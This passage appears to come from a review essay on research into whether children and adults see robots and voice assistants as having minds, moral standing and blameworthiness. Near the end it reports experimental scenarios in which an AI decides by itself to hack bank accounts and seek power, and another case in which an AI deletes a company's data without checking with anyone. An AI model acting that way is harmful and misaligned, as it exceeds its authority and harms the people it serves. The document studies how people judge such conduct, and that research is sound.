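The researchers also compared children with high and low exposure by splitting the sample at the median score, which was 5 out of 7. The "lower" group contained every child who scored from 0 to 5, including 39 who scored exactly 5. A child who talked to Alexa several times a week could be in the same group as one who had never heard of it, and in a different group from a child who scored one point higher. Such a split discards information and can hide a real relationship. The correlation of 0.17 avoids this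 problem because it uses the full range of scores.

In that comparison, high-exposure children appeared to distinguish more between technology and living things on psychology, which seems to contradict the finding that they attributed more psychology to machines. The way the researchers measured the distinction may explain this. They expressed each child's ratings of living things and of technology as distances from the sample average, then took the size of the gap between those distances. A child who rated people and animals like everyone else, but credited machines with far more feeling than other children did, would therefore have a large gap without necessarily drawing a sharper line between machines and living things. The difference between the groups was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for children's attitudes to technology.

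A more basic concern is that some respondents may not have been children. Festerling and colleagues recruited families during the pandemic through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They discarded 137 of 280 responses because the respondents answered too quickly, gave inconsistent ages or genders for the child, or got a simple sum wrong. They acknowledge that an adult pretending to be a child could still have passed these checks.

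The answers about humans suggest that some careless responses remained. Humans are alive, grow, eat, move by themselves and die of old age, but respondents credited them with only 3.73 of these five biological attributes on average. The four- to seven-year-olds in Bernstein's study, who answered a similar set of questions in person, gave a human 4.97. Careless answers tend to weaken correlations, so any real effect of exposure could be larger than this survey suggests.

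Flanagan and colleagues found no link with exposure in their interviews, so their study doesn't support a large effect either. But they measured exposure by counting the types of technology children had used, so a child who occasionally asks Alexa for a song could get the same count as one who talks to it every night.

Festerling and colleagues suggest that the kind of exposure matters more than the amount. Robot studies often involve children who build or program the robots and so learn how they work. A child who talks to a smart speaker hears only its replies, which imitate human conversation. Lessons could therefore lead children to attribute less of a mind to machines, while ordinary use leads them to attribute slightly more. This would reconcile the findings, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of exposure directly.

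### What children learn from their parents

A stronger correlation would still not show that talking to a voice assistant changes a child's beliefs. Children who already think of Alexa as a companion may use it more or ask to have it in their bedroom. Parents could also influence both use and beliefs, because they decide which devices to buy and talk about them in front of their children. If a mother buys a speaker for every room and thanks Alexa, her child may use it more and be more likely to believe it has feelings, even if using it has no effect on that belief.

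Druga, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *How smart are the smart toys?*, looked for similarities between parents and children. They recruited 30 parent-child pairs near Boston, with children aged 4 to 10. Each person watched videos of a mouse and a small toy robot finding their way through a maze, rated how smart each was, and steered the robot through a maze by remote control. Parents and children took part separately.

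Children aged eight to ten gave ratings close to their own parents', while younger children's ratings were no closer to their parents' than to anyone else's. The researchers conclude that parents heavily influence children's views of machine intelligence by the age of eight, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten older children. The comparison group also mixed unrelated adults and children of all ages, so the older children may have answered more like adults in general. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare each older child's ratings with those of other children's parents. In 21 of the 30 pairs, parent and child chose the same animal or machine as smarter, but most parents and most children chose the robot, so many pairs would have agreed by chance.

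The study concerns intelligence, and parents may have more or less influence on children's beliefs about feelings than on their beliefs about intelligence. Only one of the younger children mentioned the robot's emotions or wants, and none of the older children or parents did. If parents pass on their own views, conversation at home could be one reason children see less feeling in machines as they grow older.

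Families also disagreed about what programming implies. A nine-year-old thought the mouse was smarter because humans had programmed the robot, and the child's mother agreed that a robot under human or software control was not smart. An eight-year-old thought that programming helped the robot get through the maze more easily. Learning that people program robots may therefore lower or raise children's opinion of a robot's mind.

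### Telling children what a robot lacks

Experiments can separate cause from effect because researchers decide which children receive an explanation. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, note that telling children a robot is mechanical had little effect in earlier research, and they tested the more specific message that the robot lacks human psychological capacities. The distinction matters because a child can accept that a robot is a machine and still think it gets lonely. Festerling and colleagues report that even after hearing this message, children placed the robot between humans and computers.

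In another experiment, with 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot itself told some of them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to it and trusted it less than the others, and the results suggest this was partly because they anthropomorphised it less.

Van Straten, Peter and Kühne tested whether showing children who controls a robot changes how they see it. Each of 168 children aged seven to ten met a Nao robot once. A person operated the robot by remote control, openly for some children and secretly for others, and the robot described itself to some of them. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and anthropomorphised it less. The robot's self-description had neither of these effects, but it made children see the robot as less similar to themselves. Neither knowing about the operator nor hearing the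 self-description changed how alive the robot seemed, how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it.

These experiments support part of the correction view, since explanations can reduce the human qualities that children see in a robot. But a child's attachment to a robot may not depend on believing that it has a mind. Van Straten says in *Children and robots future friends* (University of Amsterdam, 2021), which describes her doctoral thesis, that children may consider robots potential friends whatever they know about the machines' limitations. Supporters of the new category hypothesis could cite such a friendship as a relationship that fits neither a person nor an ordinary object.

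Longer programmes might achieve more than a single explanation. *A child-robot theater afterschool program can promote children's conceptualization of social robots* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes nine weeks of hour-long sessions at a primary school in Virginia with many low-income pupils. Children aged 6 to 10 drew, danced, made music and acted with five kinds of robot, then performed a play with them. Lectures took up half of each session, including one given by a Nao robot on what robots can and cannot do. Of the 38 children in the programme, 21 answered questions about the mental capacities of robots, babies and beetles before and after it.

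Dong and colleagues report that the children saw robots as having limited emotional and social abilities, and came to a more realistic understanding of what robots can sense and do. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering the questions a second time or from other things the children learned that autumn. Attendance was also voluntary. Because the programme combined lessons with play, the results cannot show which of them mattered. Having a robot give the lecture may also have worked against its content, since a robot that teaches looks capable of thinking.

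Lessons about one machine may also not carry over to another. *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which concerns AI lessons for preschoolers, describes an earlier study in which Mioduser had children program robots and then explain what the robots were doing. The children kept to technical explanations even as the robots' behaviour became more complex, but went back to more psychological descriptions when asked about robots they had not programmed. If this is typical, a child could understand a classroom robot and still believe that the smart speaker at home gets upset.

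### From scripted assistants to chatbots

Festerling and colleagues studied children in about 2020 and 2021, when voice assistants still relied on scripts and often failed to understand. Those failures may have helped children see the machine's limits, as they did for the six-year-old who decided that Alexa could not get upset. Chatbots can usually continue the conversation, and their mistakes, such as a made-up fact, are much harder for children to notice. More exposure to chatbots might therefore do less to correct children's beliefs, and could strengthen their impression that the machine has a mind.

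Simple explanations are also less convincing for chatbots. A child can reason that Alexa tells a joke because somebody wrote the joke and programmed the device to tell it. Nobody writes a chatbot's individual replies, so that explanation no longer quite works. An accurate one has to cover how a program can learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce sentences about sadness, which is hard to explain to a six-year-old.

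Researchers will also need better measures of exposure. A score based on the number of devices and weekly use does not distinguish a child who asks a chatbot for help with fractions from one who tells it about being bullied. To find out whether chatbots change children's beliefs, researchers could recruit families who already plan to use one and randomly assign them a version that talks like a friend or a version that talks like a reference book. They could question the children before they start and again a year later. They should also ask about a machine the children have never used, to see whether any change extends beyond the chatbot.

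## Do children think a robot can be wronged?

Many children think that people can wrong a robot, though most also think it is fine to own and sell one. Neither view follows from believing that a robot has feelings. A child might think that a robot gets sad and still see nothing wrong with locking it away, or might object to hitting it just because somebody paid for it. Researchers have asked children what people may do to a robot, and why, sometimes just after the children had watched an adult mistreat one.

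### Robovie in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, the wheeled humanoid that some of the Italian children had seen in pictures. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 percent of the children gave. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that the game didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter led it into the closet anyway, and a colleague interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

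A hidden operator controlled Robovie, which let the robot converse far better than it could have by itself. The children were therefore judging a machine that seemed able to argue its own case. The table gives the percentage who sided with Robovie on some of the main questions.

| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
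| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| It should have the right to vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Children thought Robovie had some moral claims but not others. Nearly nine in ten agreed that it deserved its turn. Just over half objected to putting it in the closet, where the harm it complained of was psychological. 98 percent said it would be wrong to put a person there in a similar situation, and every child said it was fine to put a broom there. Few children thought Robovie had a right to liberty, and only about one in ten said that nobody could sell it.

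Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test to children's judgments about putting Robovie in the closet. To pass, a child had to object, say that the act would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and give a moral reason such as harm or unfairness. For Robovie, 31 percent of the children passed. Only 74 percent passed when the victim was a person, so the test misses many children who do have moral objections.

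Some children thought Robovie was treated unfairly without being sure that it could feel. Among the 15-year-olds, 73 percent called the interruption unfair but only 43 percent said that Robovie had feelings, so at least 30 percent called it unfair without saying that Robovie had feelings. A statistical grouping of all the answers also identified eight children who scored high on moral questions but fairly low on whether Robovie had a mind. These children may have been applying the game's rule that every player gets a turn.

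The refusals are hard to interpret. The children were also asked to imagine that aliens had arrived on an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. In this scenario, 63 percent said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79 percent said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. The researchers used this story to test whether robots matter to children when no human interests are involved. They apparently do for many children, although a story about invading aliens may itself create sympathy for whoever was there first.

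The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ reliably, but the 15-year-olds were more sceptical. On a scale of 14 moral questions, the three groups averaged 8.3, 8.9 and 5.6. Kahn and colleagues did not interview adults, and they caution that adolescents could be the most sceptical age group.

### A boy, a robot and a toy bear

Reinecke and colleagues compared children with adults, using short illustrated stories instead of a live robot. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called Drew a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said whether each act hurt Drew, whether Matt meant to do it and whether he should get in trouble. They also judged Drew on four capacities related to agency, such as planning, and four related to experience, such as fear. In the second experiment,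 156 American adults with an average age of 34 answered the same questions online. The table shows the average ratings from 0 to 3.

| Rating | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Harm suffered | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

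Children and adults differed much more over whether the robot could feel than over whether it could think. Adults thought the robot had a good deal of agency, but they rated its capacity for experience at 0.34, about a fifth of the children's 1.75. They also thought that Matt's behaviour hurt the robot no more than it would hurt a toy bear. Participants in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* also consistently doubted that a robot could feel much pain, even when it could detect and simulate emotions.

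The adults' views on punishment fit this pattern less well. They thought Matt deserved less punishment for mistreating a robot than for mistreating a boy, but only by 0.37 points, while their ratings of harm differed by about 1.5. They may have wanted to punish Matt for his aggression or for risking damage to something valuable. Wanting to punish someone who attacks a robot is therefore weak evidence of believing that the robot has moral standing.

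The comparison between the age groups also has limits. The children answered an experimenter, while the adults filled in an online form for 25 cents, and the two groups grew up in different decades. In the first experiment, the children's ages were too unevenly spread to show when their views begin to change.

For the third experiment, Reinecke and colleagues recruited children more evenly across the ages of 5 to 10 and analyzed the answers of 148. Each child now judged the boy, the robot and the bear. The researchers asked whether Matt's behaviour was okay instead of asking about hurt, since a child might believe that a robot suffers but not care. On average, children judged mistreating the robot slightly more acceptable than mistreating the boy (a difference of 0.31) and mistreating the bear much more acceptable (1.14).

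Children who saw more experience (the capacity to feel) in a character were more likely to object to its mistreatment. The coefficient for this link was 0.24, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.32, compared with 0.13 for agency (the capacity to think), with a margin from 0.05 to 0.20. The margins overlap, so these figures alone do not firmly establish that feeling matters more than thinking. The adults' answers support that ranking more clearly, because how much harm they thought Drew suffered depended strongly on experience (0.77) and not reliably on agency.

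As children got older, they rated the robot further below the boy on both dimensions, and the drop was steeper for experience (a coefficient of -0.34) than for agency (-0.22). Their moral judgments moved in the same direction, but much less (-0.10), which fits the interviews by Flanagan and colleagues. Children's belief that a robot can feel seems to fade faster than their belief that people should treat it decently.

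These are correlations, so they cannot show that seeing feelings in a robot causes moral concern. A child who has learned not to hit things might assume that if hitting the robot is wrong, it must feel pain. To test which causes which, researchers have to control what kind of mind the robot appears to have, as Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did by describing identical robots differently.

### Giving tokens to a robot

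A child can say that a robot deserves kindness without giving anything up. The fourth experiment therefore used a dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide something valuable. Each of 151 children aged 5 to 10 received four tokens and could keep them to exchange for a prize or give some away. They played separately with a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock.

The boy and the robot each received more than the rock, and these were the only clear differences. Gifts to the robot did not differ reliably from gifts to the boy or the bear, so the lack of a difference between the robot and the boy is weak evidence that children valued them equally. Older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock, relative to what they gave the boy.

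Children gave more to characters in which they saw more mind, even after the researchers controlled for which character it was. Agency and experience mattered about equally, with coefficients of 0.11 and 0.12, both only just statistically significant. Experience had mattered more in the third experiment, but that difference disappeared when children had to give something up to be generous. One possible reason is that a recipient needs to be able to choose a prize to use a token, whereas it needs to be able to feel to be hurt by a push.

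Some children gave up a prize for the rock, which is a problem for the experiment. Reinecke and colleagues had hoped that asking children to give up a prize would reveal whether they were only pretending that the rock mattered, since a child who was pretending should keep the prize. They acknowledge that an experimenter watched every choice, which may have made the children more generous, and they recommend letting children give in private.

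Gifts to the rock roughly measure how much children share simply because an adult has given them the chance. Children gave the robot more than the rock, which is some evidence that they were concerned for it. But they did not reliably favour the robot over the bear, so the game cannot show that they see robots as more than toys.

### Are children pretending?

Severson and Carlson's question, whether children believe what they imagine about robots, applies especially to stories. In the first experiment by Reinecke and colleagues, children rated the harm to the toy bear at 2.04 out of 3. Few of them can have thought that a real toy bear suffers when somebody calls it names. But toy bears in stories often have feelings, so the children may have answered as they would about a character in a picture book.

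Pretence does not easily explain why the robot scored higher than the bear. Children often pretend with stuffed animals, so if they were only playing along, the bear should have scored at least as high. Reinecke and colleagues remain open to the possibility that younger children really believe robots have minds and moral standing, partly because other research finds that young children extend moral concern widely.

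Kahn and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that the children who met Robovie were pretending. The children mostly kept to their views for an hour, even when interviewers pressed them to explain. Their behaviour matched what they said. Also, in a 2010 dissertation, Severson had asked children aged 7 and 10 directly about pretence. When a child said that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel a touch, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children acknowledged pretending about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo.

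Severson's result is the most convincing of the three because it separates the robot from a toy. Consistency is a weaker argument, since children can keep up a game for more than an hour. The behaviour is also less clear than the researchers suggest. Almost all the children hugged Robovie, but only 3 percent said more than a word or two when the experimenter put it in the closet, and the researchers' example of such a response is "Woah!" Children may have kept quiet because they were reluctant to challenge an unfamiliar adult, and nobody tested whether they would have defended a person. Still, most of the evidence that they thought Robovie had been wronged comes from the interview.

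### Do children just say yes?

A more serious problem with the youngest participants' answers is that small children tend to say yes. In the first experiment by Reinecke and colleagues, children answered yes or no before saying how much the act hurt Drew. When the researchers counted only the yes-or-no answers, they found no difference between the boy, the robot and the bear. The bear's average of 2.04 also means that at least two thirds of the answers about it were yes. Much of the harm children reported in that experiment could therefore come from the form of the question.

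The third experiment is less open to this objection, because children chose between "okay" and "not okay", and they still placed the robot much closer to the boy than to the bear. One answer from the Robovie interviews also suggests that older children do not simply agree. To test whether participants believed Robovie was acting by itself, Kahn and colleagues told each of them that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling it, and asked whether that child was right. A person was in fact controlling Robovie, but 81 percent of participants disagreed with the other child. These participants were at least nine, however, so their answers are weak evidence about four-year-olds.

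A habit of saying yes would also have made children seem less supportive of Robovie's liberty, because they were asked "Can a person own Robovie?", and more supportive of its right to vote, because they were asked whether it should vote. The wording might explain some of the gap between those two answers, especially among the 9-year-olds. But children also denied robots a right to liberty in a later study, where they were asked whether owning and selling one was "all right or not all right".

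### Harm to the robot or to its owner

That later study also provides the best test of whether children object to harming a robot because they are worried about property. Kahn and colleagues recognized this ambiguity in their earlier research, in which 76 percent of children gave moral standing to the robot dog AIBO, compared with 86 percent for a live dog. Two of the five questions asked whether it was okay to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. AIBO sold for about 1,500 dollars, and a child could say no to both only because destroying an expensive machine is wasteful.

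Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, asked 120 children to explain their objections. Half were aged 8 or 9 and half 14 or 15. Each met Momo, either a small toy robot with an iPhone for a face or the phone alone showing the same face. Momo told a joke, played music and often misunderstood questions. After about eight minutes, an assistant came in and asked Momo the same question five times without getting a proper answer. The assistant said this was frustrating and hit Momo on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and said it had lost some data.

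Shen then asked about hitting Momo, a person, a pet and a basic mobile phone. The strict test, much like the one for Robovie, required a reason that concerned the victim itself. "Momo will be sad" counted, but "Its owner will be sad" did not. The table shows the percentages for simple objections and for those that passed the test. Figures for the phone combine children who met the robot and children who met the on-screen version.

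| What somebody hits | Not all right, ages 8–9 | Not all right, ages 14–15 | Wrong for its own sake, ages 8–9 | Wrong for its own sake, ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo with a robot body | 100 | 90 | 93 | 43 |
| Momo on a phone screen | 100 | 57 | 47 | 17 |
| Basic phone | 68 | 38 | 4 | 0 |

About two thirds of the younger children objected to hitting an ordinary phone, but almost none objected for the phone's sake. Concern for property can therefore produce many "not okay" answers, including in the interviews by Flanagan and colleagues and the stories by Reinecke and colleagues. Reinecke and colleagues concede that their question cannot separate concern for property from concern for the thing itself. Concern for property does not explain the younger children's views of the robot, since 93 percent of them objected for the robot's sake. It may explain more of the teenagers' answers,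 since nine in ten said that hitting the robot was wrong, but fewer than half of them said so for the robot's sake.

The seriousness ratings support the same conclusion. Of the 60 participants whose objections to hitting Momo did not pass the strict test, 36 still rated the act 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 9. All 36 had mentioned harm to people, usually damage to somebody's property.

Shen counted a child's statement that Momo has feelings as a reason that concerned Momo's own sake, even if the child did not add that hitting would hurt those feelings. Without this allowance, 77 percent of the younger children and 30 percent of the teenagers passed the test for the robot, so the age difference does not depend on the allowance.

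Knowing that a robot is programmed does not necessarily stop children from caring about its feelings. Of those who objected for the robot's sake, 36 percent of the younger children and 54 percent of the teenagers appealed to what Shen calls artificial emotion, meaning feelings that a machine has or displays because people built or programmed it that way. One 14-year-old argued that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Children's previous use of phones, robots and computers did not reliably predict their moral judgments.

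A body made a large difference, but worry about physical damage explained little of it. When Shen left out reasons about physical harm, the percentages for the robot did not change. Most children who defended Momo talked about its feelings, and they were more willing to say that a robot on the table had hurt feelings than that the same face on a screen did. Children may therefore give less moral consideration to a chatbot on a tablet than to a humanoid, even if the chatbot is much better at conversation.

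### What pets show about ownership

Shen's questions about pets help explain why children thought people could own Robovie. Almost every participant said that hitting a pet was wrong for the pet's own sake. But hardly any thought it wrong to own or sell one, and they gave much the same answer for Momo. So a child can say that people may sell a robot without denying that they can wrong it. The child may see the robot as something like a dog, whose owner must not be cruel to it.

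The 8- and 9-year-olds did treat the robot much like a pet. When Shen asked whether scientists could test a new kind of medical scan on it, 69 percent of these children said it had a right not to be experimented on, compared with 93 percent for a pet. Only 3 percent of the teenagers granted the robot this right, although 70 percent granted it to a pet. The teenagers objected to hitting the robot but otherwise gave it roughly the same standing as the phone.

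### Does a robot deserve a fair share?

Children may think that hurting a robot is wrong without thinking that it deserves as much as a child. Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023), in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, tested this with 273 American children aged 4 to 9. In their first experiment, with 139 of the children, two characters had done a good job of tidying up, but only one sticker was left as a prize. The experimenter could either give it to one particular child or throw it away, and gave it to the child. The other character, either a second child or a robot, could not have received the sticker anyway. The task therefore tests whether children think unequal treatment is wrong in itself, even when it causes no material loss.

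On average, children thought the decision was a little unfair to the robot, but more unfair to another child. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair), they rated it 2.05 when the robot missed out and 1.53 when another child did. Children aged 4 and 5 expected the robot to be at least as angry as a child would be, while those aged 8 and 9 expected it to be less angry, although neither difference was reliable on its own. In a second experiment, which included a video of the robot's mechanical movements, children expected the child to be more upset than the robot, and older children expected a bigger difference.

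These children were less protective of the robot than those who met Robovie, 88 percent of whom said it was unfair for the robot to miss its turn. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Robovie complained and explained why. This gave children an argument to agree with, which they don't get from a picture of a robot.

### Evidence from outside North America

Most of this research comes from the United States, with some participants in Canada. The families are often privileged; in Shen's study, about six in ten participants had a parent with a graduate degree. Studies from elsewhere address the same question with methods other than the closet or the story about Drew.

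Sommer, Nielsen and colleagues (2019) ran the study in *Children’s perceptions of the moral worth of live agents* at a laboratory in Queensland, Australia. According to Ayalon and colleagues, they tested children aged 4 to 10, using a box placed over living things, robots and objects as the form of harm. The children gave robots less moral concern than living things but more than objects, which agrees with the North American findings. Older children thought it more acceptable than younger children did to harm animal-like robots and objects, but concern for humanoid robots stayed about the same across ages.

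That last result conflicts with the decline that Reinecke and colleagues found for a humanoid robot over almost the same ages. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the decline in children's moral judgments was slight and a study could easily miss it. The studies of Robovie and Momo found larger declines between middle childhood and the mid-teens, but Sommer and colleagues did not test anyone that old.

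In the newest study, *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 38 preschoolers in Changsha, China, mostly aged five or six, a car heading towards one group of characters. The children could press a switch to send it towards another group. Some characters had protected others in an earlier story and some had hurt them. After each choice, the children rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was.

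Children's judgments depended far more on how the characters had behaved than on whether the characters were human or robot. On average, children rated choices that saved well-behaved characters about 6.2 when the characters were human and 6.3 when they were robots. For badly behaved characters, the averages were about 2.1 for humans and 1.8 for robots, a small but statistically significant difference. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children grant humans some basic protection however they behave, but grant it to robots only if they behave well. They did not ask whether the children thought robots could feel pain, so they cannot say why children would grant that protection.

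The children also appeared slightly more willing to press the switch for humans than for robots, but this difference disappeared under another standard statistical analysis. More importantly, they never had to choose between a human and a robot, because every dilemma involved only humans or only robots. A child who thinks it right to save a good robot from a car might still sacrifice ten such robots for one person. Reinecke and colleagues leave conflicts between humans and robots to future research. These conflicts are the most relevant to policy, since protecting machines is least controversial when it doesn't harm people's interests.

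## Do children and adults think a machine can mean harm?

A child who objects to hitting a robot sees it as a possible victim, but a robot can also hurt people. If a Roomba runs over somebody's toe, an observer can ask whether it did so on purpose, whether it could have done otherwise, and whether it deserves blame. The answers to these questions can differ, even when a person causes the harm. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message did not mean to, but could have avoided it and deserves blame. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint does it on purpose, yet few people would blame her. Most children think a machine that causes harm did not mean to but could have avoided it, much like the driver. Most research on blame has studied adults.

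### Two meanings of "on purpose"

A child who says a machine acted "on purpose" may mean only that it did what its designers wanted, as a toaster does when it pops up the toast. Flanagan and colleagues therefore asked about choice as well as purpose.

In the harmless stories, the machine did something that somebody had programmed it to do, such as play a science game. In the harmful ones, Roomba or Nao hurt somebody's toe while doing its usual job, or Alexa or Nao said something that made somebody cry. The table shows the percentage of children who gave each answer.

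| What happened | Machine | It did this on purpose | It could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless programmed action | Roomba | 72 | 57 |
| Harmless programmed action | Alexa | 68 | 58 |
| Harmless programmed action | Nao | 69 | 54 |
| Hurt somebody's toe | Roomba | 3 | 74 |
| Hurt somebody's toe | Nao | 7 | 82 |
| Made somebody cry | Alexa | 24 | 79 |
| Made somebody cry | Nao | 19 | 84 |

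Hardly any children thought a machine had hurt someone's toe on purpose. More thought it had said hurtful words on purpose, perhaps because a remark, unlike a collision, seems aimed at a person.

With each year of age, children's odds of calling the harmless action deliberate rose by 61 percent, while their odds of calling the toe injury deliberate fell by 43 percent. Both trends make sense if older children increasingly take "on purpose" to mean "by design", since designers want the machine to clean floors without injuring toes. Age may therefore change how children understand the question as well as what they believe about the machine. Children's answers about whether the hurtful words were deliberate did not reliably change with age.

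Belief that the machines had a choice weakened more consistently with age. With each year of age, the odds of saying that the machine could have done otherwise fell by 26 percent for the injured toe and by 37 percent for the other two kinds of story. If 80 percent of seven-year-olds thought Roomba could have avoided hurting the toe (odds of 4 to 1), a 26 percent fall in the odds would mean that about 75 percent of eight-year-olds thought so. Children aged four to nine were reliably more likely than not to say that the machines could have avoided the harm, but those aged ten and eleven were not. However, with fewer than 20 children of each age, the study could easily have missed a modest majority among the oldest.

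The choice question is also ambiguous. More children said a machine could have avoided doing harm than said it could depart from a harmless program, but only the harmless stories described a machine that somebody had programmed to do one thing. Children had also just watched Roomba turn when it met furniture, so they may have thought it could turn at a toe too, which requires a working sensor but not free will.

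Still, children's answers about choice were related to their beliefs about the machine's mind. After controlling for age, children who thought a machine had more capacity for thinking and moral knowledge were more likely to say it could have avoided the harm (correlations of 0.20 to 0.29). Children who said a machine had done harm on purpose also tended to think it had more capacity to feel, except in Alexa's case. That correlation was strongest for Roomba, at 0.35, but only four of 121 children said Roomba had hurt the toe on purpose, so a few unusual children could have produced it.

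Young children do not read intentions into everything a robot does. Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* describes a study in which Italian children aged three to five could tell what a person intended or preferred from the person's gaze, but could not do the same with a humanoid robot.

### Would a robot break its programming to be kind?

Another way to study belief in choice is to ask people to predict what a machine will do next. In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard showed 32 children aged five to seven a video of either a toy robot or a boy. The robot's program made it play science games, while the boy, whose parents were scientists, always played them. The children then predicted whether the robot or boy they had seen would play a science game or a history game.

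The children expected both the robot and the boy to choose the science game when there was no obstacle, and to switch when the game was broken. Their predictions for the two differed only when playing the science game would hurt another player's feelings. In that case, most children thought the boy would switch, but they were about evenly split on whether the robot would.

The researchers also asked whether the robot or boy "chose to" or "had to" play the predicted game. Children's answers for the robot and the boy did not differ reliably in any situation, but with about 16 children judging each, the study could have detected only a large difference. This result also doesn't clearly show that children think robots choose freely, because only about half said that the boy chose freely in the ordinary situation.

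*Constrained Choice* (2021), the full study by the same researchers, added a comparison with adults. Flanagan and Kushnir (2022) report in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* that adults, unlike children, did not expect the robot to change games even when the science game was broken. Adults also expected a human child, but not the robot, to switch games to avoid upsetting someone. Children aged five to seven were again divided over whether the robot would do so.

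A child who doubts that the robot will be kind might think that it does not care about feelings or that it cannot recognize them. Only not caring comes close to meaning harm, and these experiments cannot show which of the two the children had in mind.

Flanagan and Kushnir point out that children's beliefs about people change in the other direction. Four-year-olds tend to think that a person has to follow moral rules, while older children see following them as a decision the person is responsible for. So with age, children come to see wrongdoing as more of a choice for people and less of one for machines. This may make them less inclined to blame machines as they blame people, but Flanagan and colleagues did not ask about blame.

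### When adults blame the AI

Flanagan and Kushnir report that adults generally deny that robots have free will, but are more willing to grant it to a robot that researchers describe as having feelings and mental abilities. Adults still blame AI, however. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with British and American adults about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. The table gives the average blame from one experiment, in which participants rated the AI and its user separately from 0 to 100.

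| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to get money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI decided to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided both to get money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the criminal method itself. Blame did not rise further when it also chose the goal, even though it was seeking power in that story. Blame apparently depended on who decided to commit the crime.

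Adults still judged a human more harshly for the same decision. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person's blame averaged about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made that decision. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no such difference in *Who's to Blame?*, where people blamed whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine. The bank story may have left more doubt about whether the AI was free to refuse.

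Carro and Lagnado did not ask directly whether the AI acted on purpose. In the first experiment, 26 percent of participants' explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, but they already knew from the story that the AI "took the initiative" and made its own decision. The experiments therefore show how people assign blame once they know that an AI chose a harmful act, but not when people would infer such a choice without being told.

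People can blame an AI and still hold its developer responsible. In another of the experiments, the story included a developer who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants held the developer about equally responsible in both cases. They blamed the user less than when the story had no developer, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed.

People may blame an AI's makers less when the AI seems humanlike. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo about real incidents, such as software that tagged photos with racist labels. Participants divided blame among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Some read a description that gave the AI a name, age, height and hobby. Carro and Lagnado cite Joo's finding that seeing more mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold humans less responsible.

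The link between mind and blame was much weaker in a study that resembled a jury's task. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to divide fault for accidental harms involving generative AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The AI's share of fault correlated only weakly with participants' ratings of AI's agency (0.12) and experience (0.11), and neither correlation was statistically reliable. However, those ratings concerned the AI systems that participants used in daily life, while Joo's concerned the AI in the story. Two thirds of the participants also rated AI's capacity for pain and pleasure at zero, which left little variation to correlate with blame.

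People can evidently hold a machine responsible without thinking it meant harm. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that deleted a company's data "without checking with anyone first". Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that people insisted smart driving assistants used for navigation were just tools, yet held them partly responsible for how the journey turned out, and more responsible when it went well.

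Courts cannot collect damages from an AI system, because it is not a legal person. When Nguyen and colleagues explained this and asked participants to divide the fault again, participants did not always shift the AI's share to the company that had deployed it. One participant had assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, that participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user.

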